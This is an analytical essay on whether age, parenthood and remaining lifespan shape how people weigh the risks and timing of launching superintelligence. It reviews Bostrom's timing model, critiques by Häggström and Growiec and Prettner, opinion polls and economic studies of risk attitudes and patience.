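
Forty years of votes give little sign that raising daughters changes how legislators vote on women's issues, so what legislators learn from their children probably has little effect on their votes in general. That makes self-interest a likelier explanation for the draft study's result than anything fathers learned about war.

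I would still expect a new study to find a smaller effect.

Estimates that are large by chance are more likely to be statistically significant and get published, so 7 to 11 points may overstate the true effect. But an effect that appears and disappears with the danger to a particular son is much harder to attribute to chance than a fixed difference between two groups of fathers.

### What remains of the view

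The sceptics are probably right that family doesn't sway legislators through general sympathy, since having a child of a certain sex doesn't seem to change how they vote across a whole area of policy. But the sceptics would be wrong to claim that family never matters, because a direct threat to a son did change votes on the draft, though less than ideology did.

Most catastrophic risks fall between the two cases. They threaten a child's life, as the draft did, but usually without a known date or a vote that clearly settles the matter. An official who thinks a disaster is likely within a few years might react as the fathers of draft-age sons did, but one who sees it as a vague possibility for the 2060s will probably be guided more by party and career.

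McGuirk told Tufts Now that politicians "are malleable", meaning that changing their private incentives changes their votes, though he added that his study doesn't prove that lobbying works. A child in danger is one such incentive, and money or a future job may be another. Someone running an AI company also has a private incentive if their shares rise with each new model, and those gains would benefit them much sooner than caution would benefit their children.

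## The case that people with fewer years left have more to gain from a gamble on AI

If advanced AI could cure the diseases that will otherwise kill them, people with few years left may have a stronger reason to hurry than an executive with shares. A 40-year-old can probably wait ten years for those cures, but someone in their mid-eighties probably can't. A short remaining life could therefore make people more willing to gamble with everyone's survival, even if they value their own lives as much as anyone else does.

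Bostrom sets out this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People who fear superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, often compare building it to playing Russian roulette, but someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

Bostrom's alternative comparison is to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have bypass surgery. She could die on the operating table. If she refuses, she is unlikely to die on any particular day, but the risk builds up and she can expect to live only several more months. If the operation succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Her best choice depends on how risky the operation is, how long she has left, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

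Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

### How much risk is worth taking at each age

Suppose that people have L₀ years left on average without superintelligence, and would have L₁ years left after a successful launch. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

x < 1 − L₀/L₁

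Bostrom sets L₀, remaining life expectancy without a launch, at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the age of the median person. For L₁, life expectancy after a successful launch, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Since 1 − 40/1,400 is 0.97, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97%. He also considers a success that adds only 20 years, which lowers the limit to 33%.

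These limits are averages for the whole population, but the same rule applies to one person. The ages in the table below are approximate and based on US death rates.

| Years left without AI | Success adds 20 years | Success brings 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (aged about 30) | 29% | 96% | 39% |
| 40 (aged about 40) | 33% | 97% | 44% |
| 15 (aged about 72) | 57% | 99% | 68% |
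| 8 (early eighties) | 71% | 99% | 80% |

If success adds 20 years of life, a 30-year-old risks 50 years to gain 20, while an 82-year-old risks only 8, so the older person should accept more than twice the risk. If success adds 1,400 years, age makes almost no difference, because everyone could gain far more than they could lose.

The 97% figure assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as one next year. At Bostrom's medium discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 ordinary years are worth about 18. The limit for a 40-year-old drops to 44%, and age again makes a difference. Most people may be much less patient than this. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average discount rate was about 33% a year. At that rate, the limits would be about 7% for someone with 40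 years left and 27% for someone with 8. Experiments with payments are a poor guide to matters of life and death, but they suggest that few people value a thousand extra years at close to a thousand times the value of one.

Bostrom also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus added. He therefore counts each extra year as worth less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. With 20 extra years, this adjustment to the simple rule lowers the 30-year-old's limit from 29% to 22% and the 82-year-old's from 71% to 60%.

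Bostrom expects people whose lives are hard to accept more risk, since they have less to lose. But in a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. If old people value the time they have left this highly, poor health gives them little extra reason to gamble.

### Waiting for a safer launch

A government or company that could launch superintelligence could also wait while researchers made it safer. In Bostrom's model, waiting another year lowers the chance of dying in the launch, but some people die during that year who would otherwise have lived to benefit. His solution for the best launch date amounts to launching once the chance of catastrophe has fallen to

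p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence, m₁ is their yearly risk after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. An older person has a higher m₀, so they lose more by waiting.

Suppose that the chance of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and that success brings 1,400 years of life.

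| Years left without AI | Launch when risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 11 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9 years |
| 15 | 38% | 2½ years |
| 8 | 54% | none |

The 30-year-old and the 82-year-old could agree about the danger and still want launch dates eleven years apart. Even with a potential gain of 1,400 years of life, age matters a great deal when they can choose to wait, because the older person probably won't live long enough to benefit. Age would be almost irrelevant with the same gain if the only choice were between launching now and never launching. The model treats each person's yearly risk of death as constant, although it actually rises with age, so the waiting times are only rough estimates.

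Safety progress can favour an early launch if it is either very fast or very slow. Someone with 40 years left and a starting risk of 50% should launch immediately if progress is 1% a year, because the risk falls too slowly to justify waiting. They should wait nine years if progress is 10% a year, but only about four if it is 50%, because the danger falls so quickly. Discounting at 3% lengthens the nine-year wait to eleven, since distant benefits count for less. But if life after a launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

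Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore favours moving quickly until such a system exists, then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He also points out that an effective treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence would make longer delays worthwhile. Older people would benefit most from such a treatment, so their reason to hurry depends on it not arriving in time to help them.

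### Children, grandchildren and parents

Older people who love their grandchildren may prefer a later launch than their own interests would suggest, because the grandchildren have many more years to lose. But Bostrom notes that younger people love their parents and grandparents, and may accept an earlier launch for their sake. He thinks these concerns are "roughly a wash".

Concern for family can bring older and younger people to about the same waiting time. Based on the figures above, a 72-year-old with 15 years left would wait two and a half years if she considered only herself, but about five if she had two 40-year-old children and gave each half the weight she gives herself. A 40-year-old who gave each of two 72-year-old parents half weight would also wait about five years, instead of nine.

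Bostrom's balance between concern for parents and concern for children doesn't hold for a group of older decision-makers. Few 72-year-olds have living parents, so concern for family pushes almost all of them towards delay. If the 72-year-old also has four grandchildren with 70 years left, each weighted at a quarter, she would wait about seven and a half years, three times as long as she would for herself alone. The balance also requires people to care as much about their parents as about their children, and many parents would probably say they don't.

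### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out much of what people care about. Häggström cares about future generations and complains that Bostrom's calculations don't reflect that concern, though Bostrom gave great weight in earlier work to the vast number of people who might live in the far future.

Even a modest concern of this kind can remove most of the age gap. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 40 more years of their own life, so that a fatal launch would lose them both this and their remaining years. If success adds 20 years, the limit on acceptable risk falls from 29% to 18% for the person with 50 years left, and from 71% to 29% for the person with 8. If success adds 1,400 years, the limits stay above 90%, and they would fall below 60% only if the person valued humanity's survival as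 much as about 1,000 years of their own life. So the argument that age makes people reckless depends on older people caring very little about what happens after they die.

Häggström also argues that Bostrom should ask what people want instead of measuring their well-being. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He calls it paternalism to reply that people misunderstand their own interests. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Häggström is 58, so the simple rule implies that he should accept more risk than a younger colleague.

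Bostrom says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Answering readers online, he said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it was worth working out separately because it might form part of a more complicated view. He also argued that governments in practice do much more for present citizens than for future people. That is probably true, but someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still care a great deal whether future people exist at all.

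His disclaimer is reasonable for a philosopher exploring one set of assumptions. Häggström fears that policymakers will repeat the surgery analogy without it, which would be less reasonable. A patient can consent to their own surgery, but no one person can consent for humanity, and people who wanted to refuse would undergo the operation anyway.

### Most lives for a few very long ones

Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. The rule treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to kill almost eight billion people so that about 240 million could have very long lives. Yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer the certain death of 97% to the gamble, because it guarantees survivors who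 could have children.

In his online replies, Bostrom said that the 97% limit is only the level of risk below which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant that such a risk would be acceptable. His later models add considerations such as the declining value of extra years. He also argued that deliberately killing part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery with survivors would also produce extreme inequality, which some people object to for its own sake.

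The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is weaker than it looks, because a launch is also a decision that particular people make. His later models are more cautious but can still favour launching at high risk. In the earlier example, with a starting risk of 50% and 40 years left, if safety progress slows to 5% a year, it is best to launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The objection shows that life expectancy is a poor measure of what people would agree to, though not that the arithmetic is wrong.

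### Risking one's own life and risking the species

People may reasonably accept a risk to themselves that they would refuse for humanity. Growiec and Prettner explain this with a model in which people face two yearly risks, m of dying individually and M of humanity becoming extinct. The model ignores other causes of impatience, so these two risks determine how much each future year counts relative to the one before it:

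- for someone who cares only about themselves, (1 − M)(1 − m)
- for someone who cares equally about every member of a family whose size stays constant, 1 − M

The selfish person has no reason to distinguish between their own death (m) and everyone's death (M), since either would end their life. For the person who cares about the family, m drops out because births replace deaths, but nothing can replace the family if everyone dies. Suppose M is 0.1% a year and m is 12.5%, as for someone with about eight years left. Each future year then counts 12.6% less than the one before it for the selfish person, but only 0.1% less for the person who cares about the family. Someone who cares about the family should therefore be as patient at 82 as at 30.

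Most people probably fall somewhere in between. Growiec and Prettner include a version based on the "selfish gene" idea, in which a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so having children makes up for only part of the parent's risk of death.

This is a problem for the surgery analogy. A grandmother who accepts a 10% chance of dying in an operation knows that her grandchildren will survive whatever happens to her. A launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone puts them at risk too. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest that this is why people may be more willing to risk their own death than humanity is to risk extinction.

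Even people who care about their descendants may not strongly support preventing extinction. If the risk of extinction is 10% a year, humanity can expect about ten more years, and cutting the risk to 9% adds only about one. Cutting it from 2% to 1% adds 50. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the danger is greater may become less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing that danger. They make an exception for measures that people are convinced will lower the risk. In this example, a cut from 10% to 1% would add 90 years. So an older official who cares about grandchildren but thinks disaster is almost inevitable might still choose the gamble.

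### How much risk the people in charge would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest chance of human extinction from AI that a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept. In their model, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but doesn't lengthen lives. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which they measure with θ. With a 3% discount rate and θ at 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With θ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about one in 87,000. When θ is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a certain ceiling, so the planner has little to gain by risking extinction.

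Growiec and Prettner doubt that anyone like this planner will make the decision. They expect it to fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, and they think these people's careers and public appearances suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". They point out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, have estimated the chance of catastrophe at roughly 10% to 25% and continue to build the technology.

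This is an impression rather than a measurement. An executive who hates the risk might still carry on, believing that rivals would otherwise get there first, and Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that competition could force leaders to take the gamble. Having few years left doesn't explain the behaviour of Altman and Amodei, who are in their early forties and, on life expectancy alone, should be more willing to wait than most senior politicians. Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the private reasons someone might want superintelligence early, and Häggström suspects that glory and ambition matter more to Amodei than money.

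### What polls show about age

If older people reason as the simple rule suggests, they should worry less about AI ending humanity or be more willing to take the chance. A YouGov poll of 1,000 US citizens in April 2023 seemed to find something like this. Among adults under 30, 60% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

But the promise of longer life can't explain the age gap. YouGov found gaps of about the same size for climate change, an asteroid impact and an alien invasion, none of which offers older people any medical benefit. Older people were also less worried about extinction in general (29%, against 62% of younger people). Only 13% of them thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, against 30% of those under 30.

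A shorter remaining life is also not a complete explanation, because concern about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age. People who lived through the Cold War may worry about nuclear war for reasons unrelated to how long they have left, which would be a cohort effect.

Polls about AI in daily life show a different pattern. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026.

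| Share more concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Aged 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Aged 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Aged 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

The oldest group has been the most concerned in every survey, although the young have nearly caught up. Older people are also the least excited. In 2026, only 4% of those aged 65 and over were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of those under 30. If many older Americans saw AI as their best chance of a longer life, more of them would presumably be excited. But most have probably never thought of AI in those terms, so the polls are weak evidence of what they would choose if they did.

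Being worried about AI is also different from wanting to delay it. An 82-year-old could be frightened of AI and still want it soon, because waiting would be even more dangerous for her, while a 30-year-old who is fairly relaxed about AI could prefer to wait ten years for a safer version.

A question about support for further AI development comes closer to that choice. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) asked a new group of eleven Americans such a question every day from April 2024, reaching 8,551 people by the end of May 2026, and scored their answers from −3 to +3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

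Older people were slightly more supportive of AI, by 0.04 points for each extra decade of age. Willingness to take risks was a much stronger predictor, with each extra point on a scale from 0 to 10 going with 0.2 points more support. People who rated themselves 8 scored about 1.2 points higher than those who rated themselves 2, while the difference between a 30-year-old and an 82-year-old was only about 0.2. This suggests that a decision-maker's general attitude to risk is a better clue to their views on AI than their age, though it doesn't prove that willingness to take risks causes support for AI.

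The age gap in Jones's survey appeared only in the later months, as support fell faster among the young. Their remaining lifespans had hardly changed, so something else must have reduced their support, and concern about jobs is a likely cause. Pew Research Center found that 73% of adults under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among those aged 65 and over, the figure rose only from 58% to 63%. Jones's evidence on older people is also limited, because the sample includes only 412 respondents aged 65 or over, all members of an online survey panel.

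A better test would ask people of different ages to choose between two launch dates for the same technology, such as 2030 with a 10% chance of killing everyone and 2045 with a 2% chance. It would tell them that success would bring cures for most diseases and ask whether they had children or grandchildren.

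## Whether children, age or expected lifespan change risk-taking and patience

Someone choosing between an early, dangerous launch and a later, safer one would draw on their willingness to take risks and their patience. Many people believe that having children changes how patient someone is. In 2013 the historian Niall Ferguson said that the economist John Maynard Keynes didn't care about the long run because he was childless, a remark for which Ferguson later apologised. In 2016 Andrea Leadsom, while competing with Theresa May to become Britain's prime minister, said that being a mother gave her "a very real stake" in the country's future. Horn and Kiss (2020) recount both episodes in *Do individuals with children value the future more?* and point out that almost nobody had tested the belief.

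Researchers know more about risk-taking than about patience, because large household surveys have included questions about risk for years. The questions don't cover disasters, but the answers can show whether having a child, ageing or a shorter expected lifespan changes the general attitudes people would bring to decisions about disasters.

### How researchers measure the two traits

The cheapest way to measure risk-taking and patience is to ask people directly. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are in general to take risks. Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023) measured patience in a similar way in *Personal Life Events and the Stability of Preferences*, asking Dutch workers how willing they were to give something up today to benefit in the future.

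People's descriptions of their own risk-taking are fairly stable over time. In *Genome–wide association study for risk taking propensity indicates shared pathways*, a study of 436,236 people in the UK Biobank health database, 26% described themselves as someone who takes risks. Among participants who answered again later, about 86% gave the same reply. Random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 61% of the time.

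But the points on a 0–10 scale have no fixed meaning. A new father who starts to see cycling in traffic as dangerous might lower his score without changing how he travels.

Economists therefore also use lotteries with real money. A participant sees a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one might pay €20 or €16 and the riskier one €38 or €1. In both, the chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Someone who cared only about average winnings would switch to the riskier lottery in the fifth row. A cautious person would switch later, so the row where a person switches measures caution.

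To measure patience, Bokern and colleagues used a list of choices between €75 in eight weeks and a larger sum eight or sixteen weeks after that, with interest rising from zero to 26.7%. In another task, participants divided €75 between an early and a late date. The researchers paid one participant in five for one randomly chosen decision, and those participants earned €77 on average.

Horn and Kiss used imaginary money and fewer questions. They asked Hungarians to choose between 10,000 forints (about €32) and a larger amount a month later, and raised or lowered the larger amount after each answer. Five answers place each person at one of 32 points on a patience scale. Someone who needs 12,500 forints to wait the month has a patience score of 10,000 / 12,500, or 0.8.

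Self-ratings and paid tasks often disagree. Bokern and colleagues found that self-employed people rated themselves as more patient than employees did, but made less patient choices in both money tasks. Neither method is clearly better. Paid tasks have real consequences, but people's choices in them vary a good deal from one occasion to the next. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* compared 358 measures of risk preference and found behavioural tasks considerably less stable over time than self-ratings. A lottery study, particularly a small one, could therefore miss a real change in caution.

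### A first child

The best evidence on parenthood comes from studies that follow the same people as they become parents. *Parenthood and Risk Preferences* (Görlitz and Tamm, 2015) used seven rounds of the German panel between 2004 and 2012, covering about 29,000 people aged 17 to 64, of whom 1,243 had a first child during the study. It compared each person's ratings with their own ratings at other times, adjusting for age and for changes that affected everyone in a given year.

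The table shows how much willingness to take risks, in points on the 0–10 scale, differed from its level more than three years before the birth.

| Time relative to the first birth | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Two years before | −0.25 | −0.32 |
| One year before | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| First year after | −0.60 | −0.36 |
| Child aged 1 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Child aged 5 | −0.53 | −0.30 |
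| Child aged 10 to 12 | −0.38 | −0.29 |
| Child over 18 | −0.08 | −0.16 |

The largest drop is 0.60 points for women and 0.42 for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after about five years for men and about twelve for women.

These changes are modest. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, is about 2.2 points, and the drop for new mothers is a little over a quarter of that. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen new mother would be more cautious than an otherwise similar woman years away from having a child about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups had the same ratings.

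The timing also fits poorly with the idea that parents become careful because they have more to lose. A ten-year-old has nearly as many years ahead as a baby, so a parent's stake in the child's future should be nearly as large, yet the caution fades. A second child should also add about as much to the stake as the first, but Görlitz and Tamm found that a second birth made no clear difference to parents' caution. The pattern looks more like an effect of new parents' daily circumstances, which ease as children grow up.

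Some of the caution appeared as early as two years before the birth, which is before conception. Couples may become careful because they are planning a family, or they may decide to have a child once they have settled down for other reasons. Görlitz and Tamm found that marriage didn't explain the early drop in willingness to take risks. Comparing the same people over time can't show whether caution leads to parenthood or parenthood leads to caution.

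Attitudes to risk seem to affect when people have children. In the UK Biobank study, mothers who described themselves as risk-takers had their first child younger than other mothers did. A survey that compares parents with childless people at age 30 will therefore partly compare bolder people with more cautious ones.

Görlitz and Tamm's published study, *Parenthood, risk attitudes and risky behavior* (2020), also looked at what parents did at work. Risky behaviour in the labour market, which Bokern and colleagues say was measured by the risk of injury at work and how much earnings varied, didn't change. This is a demanding test because people can't quickly change occupation, but new parents could still feel more cautious without acting much more cautiously.

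### New parents in the Netherlands

Bokern and colleagues could compare what new parents said with the choices they made. They surveyed 4,282 Dutch workers in May and June 2020 and used official registers to identify those who had recently had a first child. Only 61 had become parents in 2019, 57 in 2018 and 41 in 2017.

The 2019 parents were, if anything, more willing to take risks than childless people. They chose the riskier option more often in one set of paid lotteries, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but not in the other paid task, and their self-ratings of risk-taking didn't clearly differ. This seems to contradict the German finding, but the Dutch researchers observed each person at only one stage of family life. They could compare new parents only with childless people, who may have been different all along, or with people who had been parents for more than three years.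 If caution lasts for several years, as in Germany, the longer-standing parents would also have been cautious, and that comparison would have shown little difference.

The Dutch parents in the 2019 study rated themselves about 0.21 standard deviations more patient than childless people rated themselves. They also chose slightly more patiently in the money tasks, by 0.17 and 0.12 standard deviations, but those differences were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The weaker evidence from the tasks doesn't show that the parents' self-ratings were insincere, because the three estimates are similar in size and 61 people are too few to tell whether they really differ.

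Chance could also account for some of the positive results. Bokern and colleagues made 24 comparisons with childless people, eight for parents of each of the three years. Chance alone should make one or two look significant, and three did. The survey also took place during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when life with a baby was unusual in ways that might have affected the answers. Only about 12% of the 36,000 people invited completed both rounds.

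Other events in private life may affect risk-taking as much as a birth does. In one set of lotteries, the 21 people who had divorced in 2019 took fewer risks than people who had been divorced for longer, by about a third of a standard deviation. The group is very small, but the estimate is about twice as large as the difference for new parents.

### Parents who learn they are having a daughter

Pogrebna, Oswald and Haig (2018) found much larger effects in *Female babies and risk-aversion*. They gave a standard lottery list to 340 mothers in Ukraine and 186 parents in Britain who were expecting a baby or had just had one, and scored each person's caution from 0 to 10. Ukrainian mothers of daughters averaged 7.40 and mothers of sons 3.27. Among British parents who knew the baby's sex, mothers averaged 6.59 for daughters and 4.64 for sons, and fathers averaged 6.32 for daughters and 3.80 for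 sons.

Pogrebna and colleagues also checked whether knowing the baby's sex caused the difference. British parents usually learn it at a scan around the 20th week of pregnancy. Before then, mothers carrying girls and mothers carrying boys had nearly identical scores (4.48 and 4.39), as did the two groups of fathers. The researchers then followed a separate group of 95 British adults from before the scan until after the birth. Mothers scored about 4.0 at the start. Scores rose to 6.1 among those who learned they were having a girl and fell to 3.5 among those having a boy.

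The design is good, but the result is hard to believe. The baby's sex accounted for more than a third of the variation in parents' caution, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.2 standard deviations. That is more than four times the effect that Görlitz and Tamm found for having a first child, and it would be strange if learning a baby's sex changed people several times as much as having one. Lottery choices are also noisy, which should make it hard for any single fact about a person to predict so much.

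The Dutch lottery results also point the other way. If half of new parents became much more cautious and the other half hardly changed, new parents as a group should take noticeably fewer risks in paid lotteries, but new Dutch parents took slightly more. Only 37% of the people approached in Ukraine and 34% in Britain took part, although it isn't obvious why refusals would depend on the baby's sex. As with the work on legislators with daughters, a larger replication by another team would be more useful than further analysis of the same families.

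Even if the effect is real, a greater stake in the child's survival doesn't explain it, since parents of sons have just as much to lose. Parents may worry more about a girl's everyday safety, or learning that the child is a girl may change how they see themselves.

### Children and patience

Horn and Kiss tested Leadsom's belief with a representative survey of about 1,000 Hungarian adults in early 2017. Among the 955 with usable answers, the correlation between number of children and patience was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The margin of error is about ±0.06, so a strong link between children and patience is very unlikely. The result held after they allowed for age, income, education, work and attitude to risk, and when they compared people with and without children.

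They looked most closely at young women on low incomes because of an earlier study in India. Michal Bauer and Julie Chytilová had given 426 married people in southwest India choices with real payments, and found that women with young children were more patient than women without. Patience rose with the number of children, up to a point. The link held only for sons under 18 and only in poorer families. Men with and without children showed no clear difference in patience.

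The Hungarian survey found weak evidence of this. Among women under 40 with below-average incomes, the correlation was 0.178, but there were only 56 of them and the margin of error is larger than the estimate. The link disappeared when Horn and Kiss took marital status into account, because young single women were less patient than other young women. Having a partner may make it easier to wait for money, or patient people may be more likely to have a partner.

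This evidence doesn't quite answer the question Leadsom raised. A mother who can't afford to wait a month for €32 may still care a great deal about the world in 2060. Choices in money tasks are affected by how badly people need cash. Children tend to increase that need, which could hide any greater concern for the future. So the Hungarian result is good evidence against the claim that parents are generally more patient, but weaker evidence about whether they care more about what happens after they die.

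### People take fewer risks as they get older

Age is harder to study than parenthood. A person's age equals the calendar year minus their birth year, so no statistical method can separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year without a further assumption.

In *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course* (2015, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2017), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues assumed that calendar years matter because of the state of the economy. They therefore replaced the year with that year's economic growth, which goes up and down instead of rising steadily with age. They used two long surveys. One followed Dutch households from 1993 to 2011 and asked about financial risks, such as whether a person would borrow money for a profitable investment. The other was the German panel from 2004 to 2011.

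Willingness to take risks fell by 0.024 standard deviations per year of age in the Dutch data and 0.022 in the German data. The decline was steady until about 65 and slower after that. Over ten years it comes to about 0.23 standard deviations, roughly half the gap between men and women. This is almost as large as the effect of becoming a mother, and it doesn't wear off. According to the study's calculation, a society whose median age rose by ten years would have about 2.5% less investment in shares and 6% less self-employment, other things equal.

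In the Dutch data, a single survey comparing old and young people would miss more than half of the effect of ageing on caution. People born later were more cautious at any given age, by 0.014 standard deviations per year of birth. Someone a year older in the same survey was also born a year earlier, which offsets part of the ageing effect and would leave a gap of only 0.010 standard deviations.

That assumes Dohmen and colleagues were right about calendar years. If everyone in the Netherlands had instead grown steadily more cautious over those 18 years, by 0.014 a year, for reasons unrelated to the ups and downs of the economy, ageing would account for only 0.010 a year and year of birth for nothing. The data can't rule this out because both explanations predict the same answers. A range of 0.1 to 0.24 standard deviations per decade is therefore safer than a single figure.

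Several checks by Dohmen and colleagues support a real effect of ageing. The effect remained when they used share prices or unemployment in place of growth, and when they compared individuals only with their earlier selves, although the Dutch estimate was then smaller. They also found similar age differences in a 2005 experiment in which Germans chose between lotteries for real money. Everyone knows the odds in a lottery, so those differences are harder to attribute to older people seeing more danger in the world.

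When economic growth was one percentage point lower, willingness to take risks fell by about 0.026 standard deviations, roughly as much as it does with a year of ageing.

Researchers agree less about old age. Josef and colleagues (2016) used the same German panel, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reported their finding under the title *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*. Dohmen and colleagues found that average risk-taking propensity changes more slowly after 65. Both could be right if individual older people's answers change more over time while the average levels off. This is the least certain part of the curve, which matters for anyone studying officials in their seventies.

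These surveys show no sign that willingness to take risks rises towards the end of life, as it should if a shorter remaining life made people reckless. Ageing from 40 to 65 lowers the rating by up to 1.3 points on the 0–10 scale. However, Bostrom's argument doesn't require older people to enjoy risk, only to see waiting as riskier.

### A shorter expected life

The decline in risk-taking with age doesn't seem to come from having less time left. Dohmen and colleagues controlled for how often people said they considered the future one, five and ten years ahead, and the age pattern barely changed. People under about 60 thought about the future to a similar extent whatever their age, and only older people gave it less weight. More than 70% of the people in both surveys were under 60, so the check provides little evidence about the ages at which remaining lifespan would start to matter.

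Self-reported patience may decline with age. In the Dutch survey by Bokern and colleagues, people rated their own patience about 0.2 standard deviations lower for each extra decade of age, but older and younger people were about equally patient in the money tasks. Because this was a single survey, the difference in ratings could reflect when people were born rather than how old they were.

The money tasks could hardly have detected the effect of a shorter life. On the rough figures used earlier, a 72-year-old with 15 years left has a yearly chance of dying of about 1 in 15, or about 1% over eight weeks. For someone in their early eighties it is about 2%. If they cared only about living to collect the money, interest of 1% or 2% would be enough for them to wait, and the lowest interest above zero in the task of dividing €75 was 4%. But a 72-year-old is far less likely than a 40-year-old to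 survive another 25 years, so the two could have very different stakes in 2050 even if they made identical choices about the €75.

A better test needs a decision whose benefits arrive over decades, and people whose life expectancy differs for reasons outside their control. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, found both among people at risk of Huntington disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so the researchers could compare people who started with the same risk but differed in whether they turned out to have the disease.

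People with the mutation completed less education and less job training. The researchers estimate that a 10% shorter life expectancy goes with about 10% lower college attendance, an elasticity of about 1.0. If that held over a larger range, cutting life expectancy from 80 to 60 years would reduce a 60% attendance rate to 45%.

The findings on Huntington disease are the clearest evidence that people with less time ahead invest less in the future. But these people may not have become less patient, since even a perfectly patient person would value a degree less with fewer years to use it. The disease also affects thinking and movement, so early symptoms could have made studying harder for some. Because the benefits of a degree go mainly to the person who earns it, someone with a short life could reasonably skip college and still make large sacrifices for a child who will live to 90.

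For a short life expectancy to change people's choices, they also have to believe it. NBER's *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), a summary of related work by the same three researchers, reports that untested people at risk of carrying the Huntington mutation put their chance of having it far below the true figure. Many avoid the test, although it is accurate and fairly inexpensive, apparently because they would rather not know. If people respond this way to a 50% chance of a fatal disease in their own family, life tables may be a poor guide to how long decision-makers think they have left. People could avoid thinking about a distant catastrophe for the same reason, and parents might have a stronger motive to do so because the thought is worse for them.

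### From everyday caution to a small chance of disaster

In theory, a slight increase in caution could barely affect everyday choices but greatly affect choices about catastrophic risk. Suppose someone can pay to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing part of their wealth. In the standard economic model, the most they should pay depends on θ, the same measure of how quickly extra wealth loses its value that Growiec and Prettner used.

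| Possible loss | Most worth paying, θ = 1 | Most worth paying, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of wealth | 0.0105% of wealth | 0.0111% of wealth |
| 50% of wealth | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 90% of wealth | 0.23% | 0.89% |

The more cautious person would pay only about 6% more to avoid the small loss, but nearly four times as much to avoid the large one. So new parents and older people could treat a disaster differently from everyone else, even though they behave much like everyone else in ordinary matters.

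The calculation works only if the same value of θ applies to all of a person's choices, and these studies give little reason to think it does. Nobody knows how much θ changes when a self-rating falls by 0.6 points. The Dutch lotteries paid at most €186, and the lowest chance of payment in the task that combined risk with delay was 50%. A person who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as zero will pay nothing to remove it, however cautious they are with money.

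Participants in a lottery experiment are also told the odds. People have to estimate the odds of a pandemic or an AI catastrophe themselves, so two equally cautious people may act very differently because one thinks the danger is a hundred times more likely.

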